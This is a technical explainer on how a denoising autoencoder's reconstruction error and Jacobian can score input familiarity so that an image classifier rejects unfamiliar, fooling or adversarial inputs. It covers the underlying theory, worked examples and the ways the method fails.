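# Rejecting adversarial inputs with a denoising autoencoder's confidence score: how it works and where it fails

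## What problem is the reconstruction score meant to solve?

An image classifier assigns each picture it receives to one of a fixed list of classes, but some of the pictures it could receive nearly always belong to none of them. In *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, Spigler (2017) gives the example of a linear classifier trained only on handwritten 0s and 6s, which labels a 9 as a 6. The classifier was trained correctly, but it could only answer 0 or 6, and the 9 fell on the 6 side of the border. Spigler adds a second network, a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove noise from the training images. If this network changes a new image a lot, the image is probably unlike the ones it trained on. Spigler converts the size of the change into a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the classifier can decline to label an image whose score is low.

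The trouble starts in the classifier's last step. Most neural classifiers compute one number fₖ(x) for each class k and pass these numbers through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σₗ exp(fₗ(x))

Users read pₖ(x) as the probability that x belongs to class k, and the largest of these values as the classifier's confidence. But the denominator sums over only the known classes, so their probabilities always add up to one. With two classes, one of them gets at least half, whatever the picture shows. Except for ties on the borders between classes, the classifier assigns every possible input to a known class. Spigler calls this overgeneralisation.

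A classifier can be very confident about a picture unlike any it was trained on. In a linear classifier, the confidence depends only on which side of the border the picture is on and how far it is from the border. Suppose the number for "6" exceeds the number for "0" by 3. The confidence is then 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. A picture twice as far from the border has a gap of 6 and a confidence of 0.998, even if no training image is near it. Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, attribute this to training that rewards good borders between the classes but does nothing to confine each class to the region its examples occupy.

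Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for deep networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions. A ray leaving the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. In almost every direction, the gap between the top class's score and the others then grows with distance, so the confidence tends to 1. The theorem needs unbounded inputs, so it does not strictly cover images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, but the effect also appears in practice. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the 0 to 1 range. The network was still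 more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the resulting images.

### Three kinds of bad input

Unfamiliar natural inputs are ordinary pictures from classes outside the training set, such as the 9 above or a letter shown to a digit classifier. They occur because the world has more categories than the training set, not because someone designed them to mislead the classifier. The study of these inputs is called open set recognition.

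Fooling inputs are meaningless to people, yet the classifier labels them with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced them with an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly mutated images at random and kept a mutant if it raised the network's confidence in some class. Within 50 generations, the algorithm produced static that an MNIST network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with this pixel-by-pixel search. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only about 22%, though 45 classes reached 99%. Retraining with the fooling images as an extra class helped considerably on ImageNet after one round, but on MNIST evolution still found new fooling images after fifteen rounds. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model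 that also estimated p(x), the probability of the image itself, could give less weight to its labels wherever p(x) was low. Spigler's autoencoder is a substitute for such an estimate that takes little computation.

Such inputs still exist. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) started with small, recognisable photographs and added increasingly large changes chosen to preserve the network's original label. In a pilot with only five people, participants' recognition fell to about 8% at the largest changes, while the network kept every label with nearly full confidence.

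Adversarial examples look normal to a person. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses a definition in which the attacker takes a natural image x and finds an image x′ close to it that the classifier labels differently.

Hein and colleagues tested an ordinary MNIST network on all three kinds. The last column below gives the share of inputs that would pass if the classifier rejected low-confidence predictions, with the threshold set so that 95% of genuine digits pass.

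| Input | Mean top confidence | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.991 | 95% |
| Letters | 0.821 | 37.4% |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.654 | 12.1% |
| Noise | 0.463 | 0% |
| Noise optimised for high confidence | 1.000 | 100% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.999 | 99.2% |

A threshold on the classifier's own confidence removes plain noise but lets through more than a third of the letters. It does almost nothing against inputs that an attacker has optimised, because the optimisation can raise the classifier's confidence. These failures motivate a score computed from the input itself.

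The reconstruction score measures how closely an input resembles the training data. It directly addresses unfamiliar natural inputs and fooling inputs, because both differ from that data by definition. Letters will be harder to detect than static because they are made of pen strokes, like the training images. An adversarial example starts as a familiar image, so the score can catch it only if the small perturbation moves it measurably away from the data.

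### Autoencoders and the data manifold

An autoencoder is a network trained to output its own input. An encoder turns the image x into an internal code, a decoder turns the code back into an image r(x), and training reduces the average squared difference between x and r(x), ‖x − r(x)‖². A large enough network can do this by copying every input, so that r(x) = x everywhere. It then reproduces static as well as it reproduces digits, and its reconstruction error doesn't indicate whether an input is familiar.

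Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, closed off that solution by damaging the input first. Their version set a random selection of pixels to zero and trained the network to restore the undamaged image. The version that matters here adds Gaussian noise instead, and Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, analyse its training loss:

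L = E[ ‖x − r(x + ε)‖² ],  with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

To train a denoising autoencoder, we add independent noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of a clean image, run the result through the network, and penalise the squared distance between the output and the clean image. Copying the input no longer minimises the loss, because it leaves the noise in place. The average loss from copying is σ² times the number of pixels, or about 31 for σ = 0.2 and 784 pixels. To get a lower loss, the network has to learn regularities that separate digits from noise.

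After training, the defender feeds in a new image x without added noise and computes the residual r(x) − x. The length of the residual is the reconstruction error. Alain and Bengio proved that, for small σ, the residual points approximately in the direction of increasing data density.

The usual explanation for why a long residual indicates an unfamiliar image relies on the manifold assumption. An MNIST image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Handwritten digits differ from one another in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness and the size of a loop, so they should lie near a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. Noise pushes an image off this surface. Vincent and colleagues describe the denoising autoencoder as a map that brings the image back, taking longer steps from farther away. The assumption is plausible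 but unproven, and nobody knows the exact surface for real images.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the manifold by building a dataset whose manifold they knew. It consists of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. They attacked a classifier on these images, then searched for the point on the manifold nearest to each adversarial example, which was almost always the original image. The examples had left the manifold at nearly a right angle, so their distance from it was about equal to the size of the perturbation. A cruder test on real handwritten characters, with the manifold estimated from each image's 50 nearest neighbours, led to the same conclusion.

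This is encouraging for a familiarity score, but only up to a point. The adversarial examples do lie away from the data, though no farther than the size of the perturbation, which the attacker chooses. Stutz and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 1, and their attack was not constrained to stay near the data. When they searched along an approximate manifold instead, they still found adversarial examples, though with much more difficulty. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes an attack of the same type on artificial data, points on a sphere, that rescales the point after every step to keep it on the surface. Even a perfect measure of distance from the data would be zero for these examples. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) adds that researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples, and that defences built on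 the off-manifold explanation have a poor record.

### The option to reject

A familiarity score is useful only if the classifier is allowed to decline to answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace this idea to 1970 and define a model with a reject option as one that returns either the classifier's prediction or a special symbol meaning "no prediction". They distinguish two kinds of rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies where known classes overlap, as with a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Novelty rejection applies where the input is too unlike the training examples, and this is the kind an autoencoder can provide.

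A separately trained autoencoder can filter the inputs to any existing classifier. However, Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a filter that shares no information with the classifier cannot exploit the errors the classifier tends to make. They also list adversarial examples among the causes of novelty. Given the results of Stutz and colleagues, this holds for perturbations large enough to show up, and is least safe to assume for the small ones that attackers prefer.

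*Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced MagNet, a defence whose design reflects this difference. One part rejects inputs with a large reconstruction error. For inputs too close to the manifold to reject, a second part gives the classifier the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original, in the hope that the classifier will label the cleaned image correctly.

Any rejection rule needs a threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more inputs, and the user has to balance these rejections against the errors that remain (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025).

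### Perturbation sizes and attackers

Two measures of perturbation size are common in this literature. The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, or the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 for both. Spigler trained the autoencoder on MNIST with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2, which has a typical L2 size of 5.6. Carlini and Wagner fooled an undefended MNIST network with changes averaging 2.05 in L2 size, so an attacker can use perturbations less than half as long as that noise.

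What the attacker knows matters as much as the size of the change. An oblivious attack targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attack tries to defeat both the classifier and the rejection rule. An adaptive attacker may have white-box knowledge, which covers every parameter of the classifier and the defence, or grey-box knowledge, which covers the classifier and the kind of defence but not the defence's parameters. Labels vary between papers. The MagNet paper, for example, reports "blackbox" results for oblivious attacks by an attacker who knows the classifier completely.

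Borji's experiments show how much a detection rate can depend on whether the attacker knows about the detector. One detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, with a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images. It flagged all the unrecognisable images produced by an oblivious attack, which ignores the detector. When Borji added a small penalty on that distance to the attack's objective, the detector flagged none of the images, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. A second detector, fitted to separate data so that the attacker did not have its parameters, also flagged none. The distance-based detector is not an autoencoder, but any detector's detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker knew about it.

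### Measuring a defence

Three quantities describe how well a classifier with a reject option performs:

- The false rejection rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the rule refuses. MagNet's designers fixed it in advance on clean images, at no more than 0.1% per detector on MNIST.
- The undetected rate is the share of attack attempts that both fool the classifier and pass the rule. When the attempts are fooling inputs, Spigler calls it the fooling rate.
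- Thresholded accuracy is the share of legitimate inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. It can never exceed 1 minus the false rejection rate.

The undetected rate is the figure usually advertised for a defence, but it can't show on its own whether the defence is useful. For example, three hypothetical systems might each face 1,000 legitimate images and 200 fooling attempts. System A accepts everything and labels 990 of the legitimate images correctly. System B is the same classifier, but it multiplies all its confidences by 0.89 and refuses anything below 0.9, so it refuses every image. System C uses a working familiarity score. It refuses 30 legitimate images, labels 965 of the other 970 correctly, and lets 8 of the fooling attempts through.

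| System | Undetected rate | False rejection rate | Thresholded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| B, capped confidence | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| C, familiarity score | 4% | 3% | 96.5% |

B has the better undetected rate, but it never gives an answer. Spigler objected that earlier tests of fooling hid this kind of problem by reporting accuracy without applying the threshold. Kardan and Stanley's network, which gives each class several competing output units, shows the problem in practice. When Spigler tested it on pictures of clothing with a threshold of 99%, none of the 200 fooling attempts succeeded, but the threshold lowered its accuracy from 91.2% to 65.3%.

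## Why does reconstruction error reveal unfamiliar inputs?

The manifold picture suggests that a denoising autoencoder moves unfamiliar images farther than familiar ones. More precisely, if a network has the lowest possible training loss, its residual equals σ² times the gradient of the log-density of the noise-blurred data. In many places, a long residual is therefore a good sign of an unfamiliar input, but the residual is also zero at some points where there are no data.

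### The best reconstruction is an average

In training, the network receives only the sum x = y + ε of a clean image y and noise ε. Many clean images could have produced the same x, but the network has to return a single reconstruction r. Let m(x) be the average of those clean images, weighted by how probable each one is given x. The expected loss at x is then

E[‖y − r‖² | x] = E[‖y − m(x)‖² | x] + ‖m(x) − r‖²

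The term E[‖y − m(x)‖² | x] does not depend on r, so the loss is lowest when r = m(x). The ideal network therefore outputs m(x), which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls "the average over all plausible clean signals".

Bayes' rule gives the weights. Each clean image y counts in proportion to its density p(y) and to φ(x − y), the density of the noise that would turn y into x:

r(x) = ∫ y p(y) φ(x − y) dy / ∫ p(y) φ(x − y) dy,  with φ(ε) ∝ exp(−‖ε‖²/2σ²)

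Images near x count far more than distant ones, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.

This formula means that an ideal network can output only weighted averages of clean images, so the residual is at least as long as the distance from the input to the nearest such average. Suppose that 50 pixels near the border are black in every clean image, and therefore in every average. If static sets those pixels to 0.5, they alone give it a residual of at least 0.5 × √50, or about 3.5. It also means that an input with no residual must itself be a weighted average of clean images.

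### From the average to a gradient

The denominator of the formula is the density of the noisy images, p_σ(x) = ∫ p(y) φ(x − y) dy. It is a blurred copy of the data density, and a larger σ blurs it more. To find its slope, differentiate the Gaussian, which gives ∇φ(x − y) = (y − x) φ(x − y)/σ². Then

∇p_σ(x) = (1/σ²) ∫ (y − x) p(y) φ(x − y) dy = p_σ(x) (r(x) − x)/σ²

Dividing by p_σ(x) turns the left side into the gradient of a logarithm:

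r(x) − x = σ² ∇log p_σ(x)

*Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025) follows nearly the same steps for image restoration. Statisticians call the result Tweedie's formula because Herbert Robbins credited it to M. C. K. Tweedie. However, *A New Perspective On Denoising Based On Optimal Transport* (2023) cites an earlier source that credits the astronomer Arthur Eddington.

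The identity is exact for every positive σ. *Universal Local Error and Realized Amplification for the First-Order EDM Predictor* (2026) proves that it holds for any probability distribution of clean data, including data that are isolated points or lie on a thin surface. It depends on the noise being Gaussian, because the derivative of φ produces the factor y − x. With other noise, such as randomly blacked-out pixels, the best reconstruction under squared loss is still an average, but the residual need not be a log-density gradient.

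Alain and Bengio proved the version that applies to the unblurred data. Their Theorem 1 states that, as σ goes to 0,

r(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x) + o(σ²)

where o(σ²) stands for an error that shrinks faster than σ². The proof rewrites the residual as E[p(x + ε)ε] / E[p(x + ε)] and replaces p(x + ε) by p(x) + ∇p(x)·ε, which is accurate for small noise. In the numerator, the part p(x)ε averages to zero because the noise is symmetric, and the rest averages to σ²∇p(x). The denominator is close to p(x), and ∇p(x)/p(x) is ∇log p(x). As a check, they computed ideal reconstructions for a one-dimensional density on a grid of 1,000 points. As they lowered σ from 1 to 0.06, the rescaled residual converged to the true gradient.

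In the theorem, how small σ must be can depend on x, and p(x) must not be zero. If images lay on a thin surface, p would be zero everywhere off it, which is where the defender wants to detect inputs. The blurred density p_σ is positive everywhere, so the exact identity is the safer basis for a detector.

Vincent (2011), in *A Connection between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders*, had already linked denoising to the log-density gradient by another route, which Alain and Bengio summarise. Score matching fits a model's log-density gradient ψ(x) to that of the data without computing the constant that makes the density add up to 1. Vincent showed that matching ψ to the log-density gradient of the blurred data is equivalent to training ψ to predict (y − x)/σ², which points from each noisy image x to its clean original y. If r(x) = x + σ²ψ(x), the squared error of this prediction is ‖r(x)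 − y‖²/σ⁴, which is the denoising loss up to a constant factor. Vincent's argument required r to have this form, with ψ the gradient of some function, but Alain and Bengio's theorem does not.

### Two examples in one dimension

Suppose first that the data are single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s². Adding the noise gives a Gaussian with variance s² + σ², whose log-density gradient is −x/(s² + σ²), as Stančević and Ambrogioni (2025), in *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion*, also note. The residual is therefore

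r(x) − x = −xσ² / (s² + σ²)

With s = 1 and σ = 0.5, the residual is −0.2x, so an input at 3 has a residual three times as long as an input at 1. Less probable inputs always have longer residuals here, so reconstruction error works as a detector. The small-noise approximation gives −0.25x, which is 25% too long. At σ = 0.1, the approximation is off by only 1%.

The same formula describes an image near a flat data surface if s is large along the surface and small across it. With σ = 0.2, s = 1 along the surface and s = 0.01 across it, the ideal network undoes about 4% of a displacement along the surface and over 99% of a displacement across it. The residual is then about as long as the image's distance from the surface. Adversarial examples like those of Stutz and colleagues leave the surface at nearly a right angle, so their distance from it is about the size of the perturbation, and a small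 perturbation produces only a small residual.

In the other example, half of the data are exactly +1 and half exactly −1. The noise density that carries +1 to x is exp(2x/σ²) times the density that carries −1 to x. The average of +1 and −1 with these weights is

r(x) = (e^(2x/σ²) − 1) / (e^(2x/σ²) + 1) = tanh(x/σ²)

*Score Shocks* (Sarkar, 2026) derives the corresponding gradient for two Gaussian peaks. This case is the limit as the peaks' width goes to zero. The table below uses σ = 0.5, so r(x) = tanh(4x). The last column gives the blurred density as a share of its value at x = 1.

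| x | r(x) | Residual | Relative density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9993 | −0.0007 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 0.464 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.380 | 0.280 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0.14 |

The method works for the inputs at 1 and 2. The residual is almost zero at 1, which is a data point, and long at 2, which is outside the data. The method fails between the data points. An input at 0.5 is more than twice as probable as an input at 0.1, but its residual is longer. At 0, where there are no data, the residual is exactly zero, which is shorter than on the data.

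Many datasets combine features of both examples. For data in several Gaussian clusters, the ideal denoiser runs one denoiser per cluster and averages their outputs, weighting each by the probability that x came from that cluster. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that when the clusters are well separated and x is near one of them, this reduces to the single-Gaussian case. The reduction does not hold between clusters, where more than one cluster has substantial weight.

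### Why the residual can vanish away from the data

The residual measures how steeply the log-density rises at x, not how high the density is. The slope is zero at the top of a peak and also at the bottom of a trough. Alain and Bengio cite a 2008 paper by Ranzato and colleagues that treated reconstruction error as an energy, a quantity that is low where data are probable and high elsewhere. Bengio once held the same view but withdrew it in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), which calls the result about the slope an argument against using the error as an energy function. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) had already warned that low reconstruction error does not imply high estimated probability.

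Even without troughs, the length of the residual would be a poor measure of improbability. In the Gaussian example with σ = 0.5, consider an input two standard deviations from the mean. The residual has length 0.40 if the data's standard deviation s is 1, and 0.05 if s = 10. The lengths differ by a factor of eight, although both inputs are the same number of standard deviations from the mean.

A denoiser can be used to compare probabilities, because adding up a gradient along a path gives the total change. Alain and Bengio used this to draw samples from the learned density. In the two-point example, adding up the residual divided by σ² from 1 to 0 gives −1.31, and e^(−1.31) is 0.27, which matches the relative density in the table. But this takes many evaluations of the network for each input, and the network has to be accurate along the whole path, whereas the reconstruction error uses only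 the slope at the end of the path.

Alain and Bengio showed the same behaviour in a trained network. They sampled 10,000 points from a spiral in the plane and trained a denoising autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units and noise of σ = 0.01. When they drew the residual as an arrow at each point of the plane, the arrows pointed towards the nearest part of the spiral and shrank to almost nothing on it. The arrows also shrank to almost nothing halfway between two arms of the spiral, where they switched from pointing at one arm to pointing at the other. Alain and Bengio chose the two most visually appealing results from several training runs, so the plots show that these false zeros occur in trained networks but not how regular they usually are.

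A false zero occurs where the pulls of different clean examples cancel. For two isolated points in a space of many dimensions, this happens only near the midpoint. For two parallel lines of data, which resemble the spiral more closely, it happens all along the line halfway between them. In Spigler's illustration, the data lie on three rings, and the pulls cancel at the centre of each one. Spigler acknowledges that the residual cannot distinguish peaks from troughs, and that it may therefore give high confidence to a small set of unfamiliar inputs.

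Stančević and Ambrogioni show that, for a finite training set, every zero of the ideal residual is a weighted average of training examples. Some zeros lie close to training examples, and others lie close to the midpoint of two training images, provided that every other training image is clearly farther from that midpoint. For handwritten digits, such a midpoint input might look like a 0 and a 6 superimposed, each at half brightness. An ideal denoiser would return it almost unchanged.

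Their formulas also show how uncertainty shortens the residual on average. For noisy images with D pixels,

E‖r(x) − x‖² + E‖y − r(x)‖² = Dσ²

The right side is the average squared length of the noise. The ideal network's reconstructions miss the clean originals because several originals fit the same noisy image. The larger these misses are, the shorter the network's residuals.

This matters more when an attacker chooses the inputs than when they are random. In the two-point example with σ = 0.5, the residual at a point x near 0 is about 3x, so it is shorter than 0.01 only within 0.0033 of the midpoint. The corresponding range around the real data point at 1 is about three times as wide. A random input will seldom land on a false zero, particularly in 784 dimensions, but an attacker who can compute the residual can search for one.

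### Curvature from the Jacobian

Although the residual almost vanishes at both 0 and 1, the reconstruction behaves very differently around them. Moving the input slightly away from 1 hardly changes the output, while near 0 the output moves four times as far as the input. The Jacobian ∂r/∂x, the matrix that records how each output pixel responds to each input pixel, captures this difference. Differentiating the exact identity gives

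∂r/∂x = I + σ² ∇²log p_σ(x)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²log p_σ is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density, which describes its curvature. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) gives this formula and extends it to noise with a different spread in each direction. Subtracting I from the Jacobian and dividing by σ² therefore recovers the curvature.

In the two-point example, the derivative of r is (1 − tanh²(x/σ²))/σ². With σ = 0.5, it is 4 at the midpoint, x = 0, and 0.005 at the data point, x = 1. The curvature is therefore (4 − 1)/0.25 = 12 at the midpoint and about −4 at the data point. Curvature is positive at a trough and negative at a peak, so its sign distinguishes the false zero from the real data. Spigler's curvature factor uses this test.

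Alain and Bengio's Theorem 2 is the usual reference for the result. Strictly, they proved it for a related network that trains on clean inputs, with a penalty in place of the noise:

E[ ‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖∂r/∂x‖² ]

The penalty makes the output less sensitive to changes in the input, as does training with noise. The denoising loss equals the penalized loss up to an error that shrinks faster than σ², provided the reconstruction approaches the input as σ goes to 0. The optimal reconstruction under the penalty has the same small-noise gradient as in Theorem 1, and its Jacobian is I + σ²∇²log p(x) plus a smaller error. For a denoising autoencoder with Gaussian noise, differentiating the exact identity gives the corresponding result for the blurred data without requiring σ to approach 0.

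The Jacobian also describes the surface near x. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the network scales a small change to the input in the corresponding direction. Near a data surface, the eigenvalues are close to 1 along the surface, where the network has to preserve differences between images, and close to 0 across it, where the network removes noise. *A New Perspective On Denoising Based On Optimal Transport* shows that the ideal denoiser is the gradient of a convex function, so no eigenvalue is negative. The curvature of log p_σ is therefore never below −1/σ², however sharply the data are concentrated.

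In high dimensions, a test that averages over all directions, as Spigler's does, can miss a trough in the density between images. At the midpoint between two isolated images, the density has a trough along the line that joins them but a peak in every direction at right angles to that line. With 784 pixels, the curvature is positive in one direction and negative in the other 783.

### What changes with a real network

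The derivation assumes that training finds the best function for the true data distribution. In practice the training set is finite, and the best function for that set is not the one a defender wants. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that, without limits on the network, the optimum is the gradient of the blurred training set. This optimum reconstructs an input x as an average of the training images yᵢ, with weights proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²).

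With σ = 0.2, these weights are extremely uneven. Suppose a new digit lies at a squared distance of 36 from one training image and 37 from another. The closer image gets e^(12.5), or about 270,000, times as much weight. The optimum would therefore return something very close to the nearest training image, leaving a residual of length about 6, the distance to that image. Even for an ordinary digit, this residual would include every harmless difference in handwriting. A useful autoencoder has to fall short of this optimum and generalise between the training images, but the theorems don't cover how it will do so.

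Real networks also produce residuals that are not the gradient of any function. If the residual r were a gradient, ∂rᵢ/∂xⱼ would equal ∂rⱼ/∂xᵢ for every pair of pixels. In Alain and Bengio's network, this would require the decoder's weights to be the transpose of the encoder's, but they got much better results without that constraint. Sarkar proves that blurring by Gaussian noise always leaves a true gradient, so the violations others have measured in trained diffusion models must come from approximation error. When the residual is not a gradient, the estimated difference in probability between two inputs depends on the path used to compute it. The residual's length is still easy to compute, but it is not exactly the slope of any density.

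Training also constrains the network only where noisy training images fall. The training loss equals the ideal loss plus the squared distance between the network's output and the ideal output, averaged only over noisy images, so errors elsewhere don't affect it. In two dimensions, noise often leaves a point close to where it started, but in 784 dimensions it almost never does. With σ = 0.2, nearly every noisy MNIST image lies at an L2 distance of 5.2 to 6.0 from its clean original. Stančević and Ambrogioni describe the same effect in diffusion models, where typical noisy points lie on shells around the most probable ones.

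A defender, however, feeds the autoencoder inputs without added noise. A clean digit lies at the centre of its shell, and a perturbation of length 2.05, the average that Carlini and Wagner needed, leaves the image well inside it. The blurred density may be high near the centre, but that region has so little volume that training examples almost never fall there. So even for the inputs that matter most, the residual depends on how the network generalises inwards from noisier examples.

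Far outside the shells, the residual can be badly wrong. Alain and Bengio show a second network, trained on the spiral with too little noise, that worked well close to the data. Farther away, its arrows led to a point with no data, which they call a spurious maximum. Unlike the false zero between the arms, this point would not exist in an ideal network. The arrows around it also point inwards, as they do around a real peak, so the curvature test would accept it. Alain and Bengio report that training with enough examples and enough noise usually removed the problem. Their demonstration is in two dimensions, so it does not show how often such points occur in image models.

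### Choosing the noise level

In the two-point example with an ideal network, less noise is always better. The blurred data have two peaks only while σ is below 1, half the distance between the points. More generally, for peaks at −a and +a, Sarkar's formula gives the curvature at the midpoint as (a² − σ²)/σ⁴, where σ² includes the peaks' own width, so the midpoint changes from a trough to a peak once σ exceeds a.

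| σ | Residual at x = 1 (data) | Residual at x = 0.1 (no data) | Curvature at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.887 | Positive |
| 0.5 | −0.0007 | 0.280 | Positive |
| 1.0 | −0.238 | −0.0003 | Zero |
| 1.5 | −0.583 | −0.056 | Negative |

At σ = 1.5 the detector reverses familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The data point's residual is ten times as long as that of the input near the empty midpoint, and the curvature test identifies the midpoint as a peak. The residual correctly describes the blurred density, but the noise has merged the two data points into one peak. Alain and Bengio saw a milder form of this blurring when they sampled from a network trained in ten dimensions with σ = 0.1. The samples looked like the original data with noise of that size added.

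Too little noise can make the residual hard to detect. Suppose the data have a thickness of s = 0.1 across the surface, and an input lies 1 unit away from it. By the Gaussian formula, the ideal residual has length 0.01 when σ = 0.01, 0.5 when σ = 0.1, and 0.8 when σ = 0.2. A residual of 0.01 could easily be indistinguishable from the network's own errors. Low noise also narrows the region that training covers. On MNIST, the noise has a typical length of 0.28 at σ = 0.01, compared with 5.6 at σ = 0.2.

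A good noise level σ is therefore larger than the thickness of the data and smaller than the gaps between its separate parts. It also has to be large enough for the noisy training examples to cover the inputs the defender expects. In Spigler's illustration, σ is 0.2, between the rings' thickness of 0.1 and the holes' radius of 0.6. For real images, nobody knows the thickness or the gaps, so σ has to be chosen by experiment. Spigler cites the small-noise theorem but reports that larger noise works best in practice, and used 0.2 for the MNIST fooling tests, 0.1 for the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, and 0.3 for MNIST when training on a single digit class. The same σ also has to work for every part of the dataset. Diffusion models avoid this limitation by training a denoiser at many noise levels.

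## How does the error become a confidence score and a rejection?

Spigler's confidence score combines the length of the residual with the curvature of the log-density. For an input x with D pixels, the score is

c(x) = exp(−(α/D) · ‖r(x) − x‖) · Γ(x)

The exponential, which we can call the residual factor, equals 1 when the autoencoder returns the input unchanged and falls towards 0 as the residual gets longer. Γ(x) is the curvature factor, which lowers the score where the log-density has a trough. It depends on the diagonal of the Jacobian:

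γ(x) = (1/D) Σᵢ (∂rᵢ/∂xᵢ − 1)

Γ(x) = 1 if γ(x) ≤ 0, and exp(−β γ(x)) if γ(x) > 0

The quantity γ(x) is σ² times the average curvature over all D directions. If the average is positive, the curvature factor falls below 1. If it is zero or negative, as it should be near real data, the factor has no effect.

The designer chooses α, β and σ. A larger α makes the score fall faster as the residual grows, and a larger β makes it fall faster as γ rises above zero. The noise level σ is not in the formula, but it affects both the residual and the Jacobian through training. For small noise, the residual is roughly proportional to σ², so halving σ makes the residual about a quarter as long, and the designer would have to quadruple α to keep the same score.

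Spigler notes that many other functions would have the desired shape. The theory determines what the residual and the Jacobian measure, but not how to combine them into a score.

### One encoder for two tasks

Spigler built the autoencoder onto the classifier, although a defender could train it separately. Both use the same encoder. A softmax layer computes the class probabilities from the encoder's code, and a decoder computes the reconstruction from the same code. The classifier and the autoencoder train together, and a new image passes through the encoder only once.

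In the symmetric version, the decoder reuses the encoder's weights, transposed, and adds only its own bias terms. The whole system therefore has about as many weights as the classifier alone, which makes comparisons with an ordinary classifier fairer. Spigler also tested a decoder with its own weights.

The score does not require the classifier and autoencoder to share a code, and sharing may have a drawback because the code has to hold enough information for both tasks. A classifier can tell a 4 from a 9 without using the slant and thickness of the strokes, but a decoder needs both to redraw the digit. Spigler expects that separate networks might perform better, although sharing could help when many training images have no labels, since the autoencoder can learn from those too. Another suggestion is to have the autoencoder reconstruct the internal features of a pre-trained network, which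 may be more stable than raw pixels.

### The three rings

Spigler first tried the score on points in a plane, where a plot can show every possible input. The three classes are rings with an inner radius of 0.6 and a thickness of 0.1, centred at (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and each has 1,000 training points. The settings were σ = 0.2, α = 40 and β = 5.

The classifier alone divided the whole plane among the three classes, including the holes in the rings and the empty corner around (−1, −1). After Spigler multiplied its outputs by the score, only regions near the rings kept high values. The two factors do different parts of this work, as we can see by calculating what an ideal denoiser would give at four points:

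| Point | Residual length | Residual factor | γ | Curvature factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a ring, at radius 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.53 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Centre of a ring | 0 | 1 | 4.1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Halfway between two rings, (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Empty corner, (−1, −1) | 0.95 | 10⁻⁸ | 10 | about 0 | about 0 |

The residual factor is enough to reject points in the empty corner. At the centre of a ring and halfway between two rings, the residual is zero, so only the curvature factor lowers the score.

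The point on the ring is genuine data, but its score is only 0.53. An ideal denoiser averages over a stretch of the curved ring, so it moves the point slightly inwards, and with α = 40 even a residual of 0.03 lowers the score considerably. A threshold of 0.9 would reject this point. The score ranks the four points correctly, but a score of 0.53 does not mean the point has a 53% chance of being genuine.

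### Rejecting by the scaled class probability

To reject inputs, Spigler multiplies every class probability by the same confidence score:

p̃ₖ(x) = c(x) · pₖ(x)

The system accepts x if the largest of these products reaches a threshold τ, such as 0.9. The multiplication doesn't change the predicted label, because it scales all the classes equally. The class probabilities add up to 1, so the products add up to c(x). Spigler notes that one could read the remaining 1 − c(x) as the probability of an implicit "reject" option, but warns that the score was not designed as a probability estimate.

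The rule becomes a limit on the residual when we solve it for ‖r(x) − x‖. If the top class probability is p and the curvature factor is 1, the system accepts x when

‖r(x) − x‖ ≤ (D/α) · ln(p/τ)

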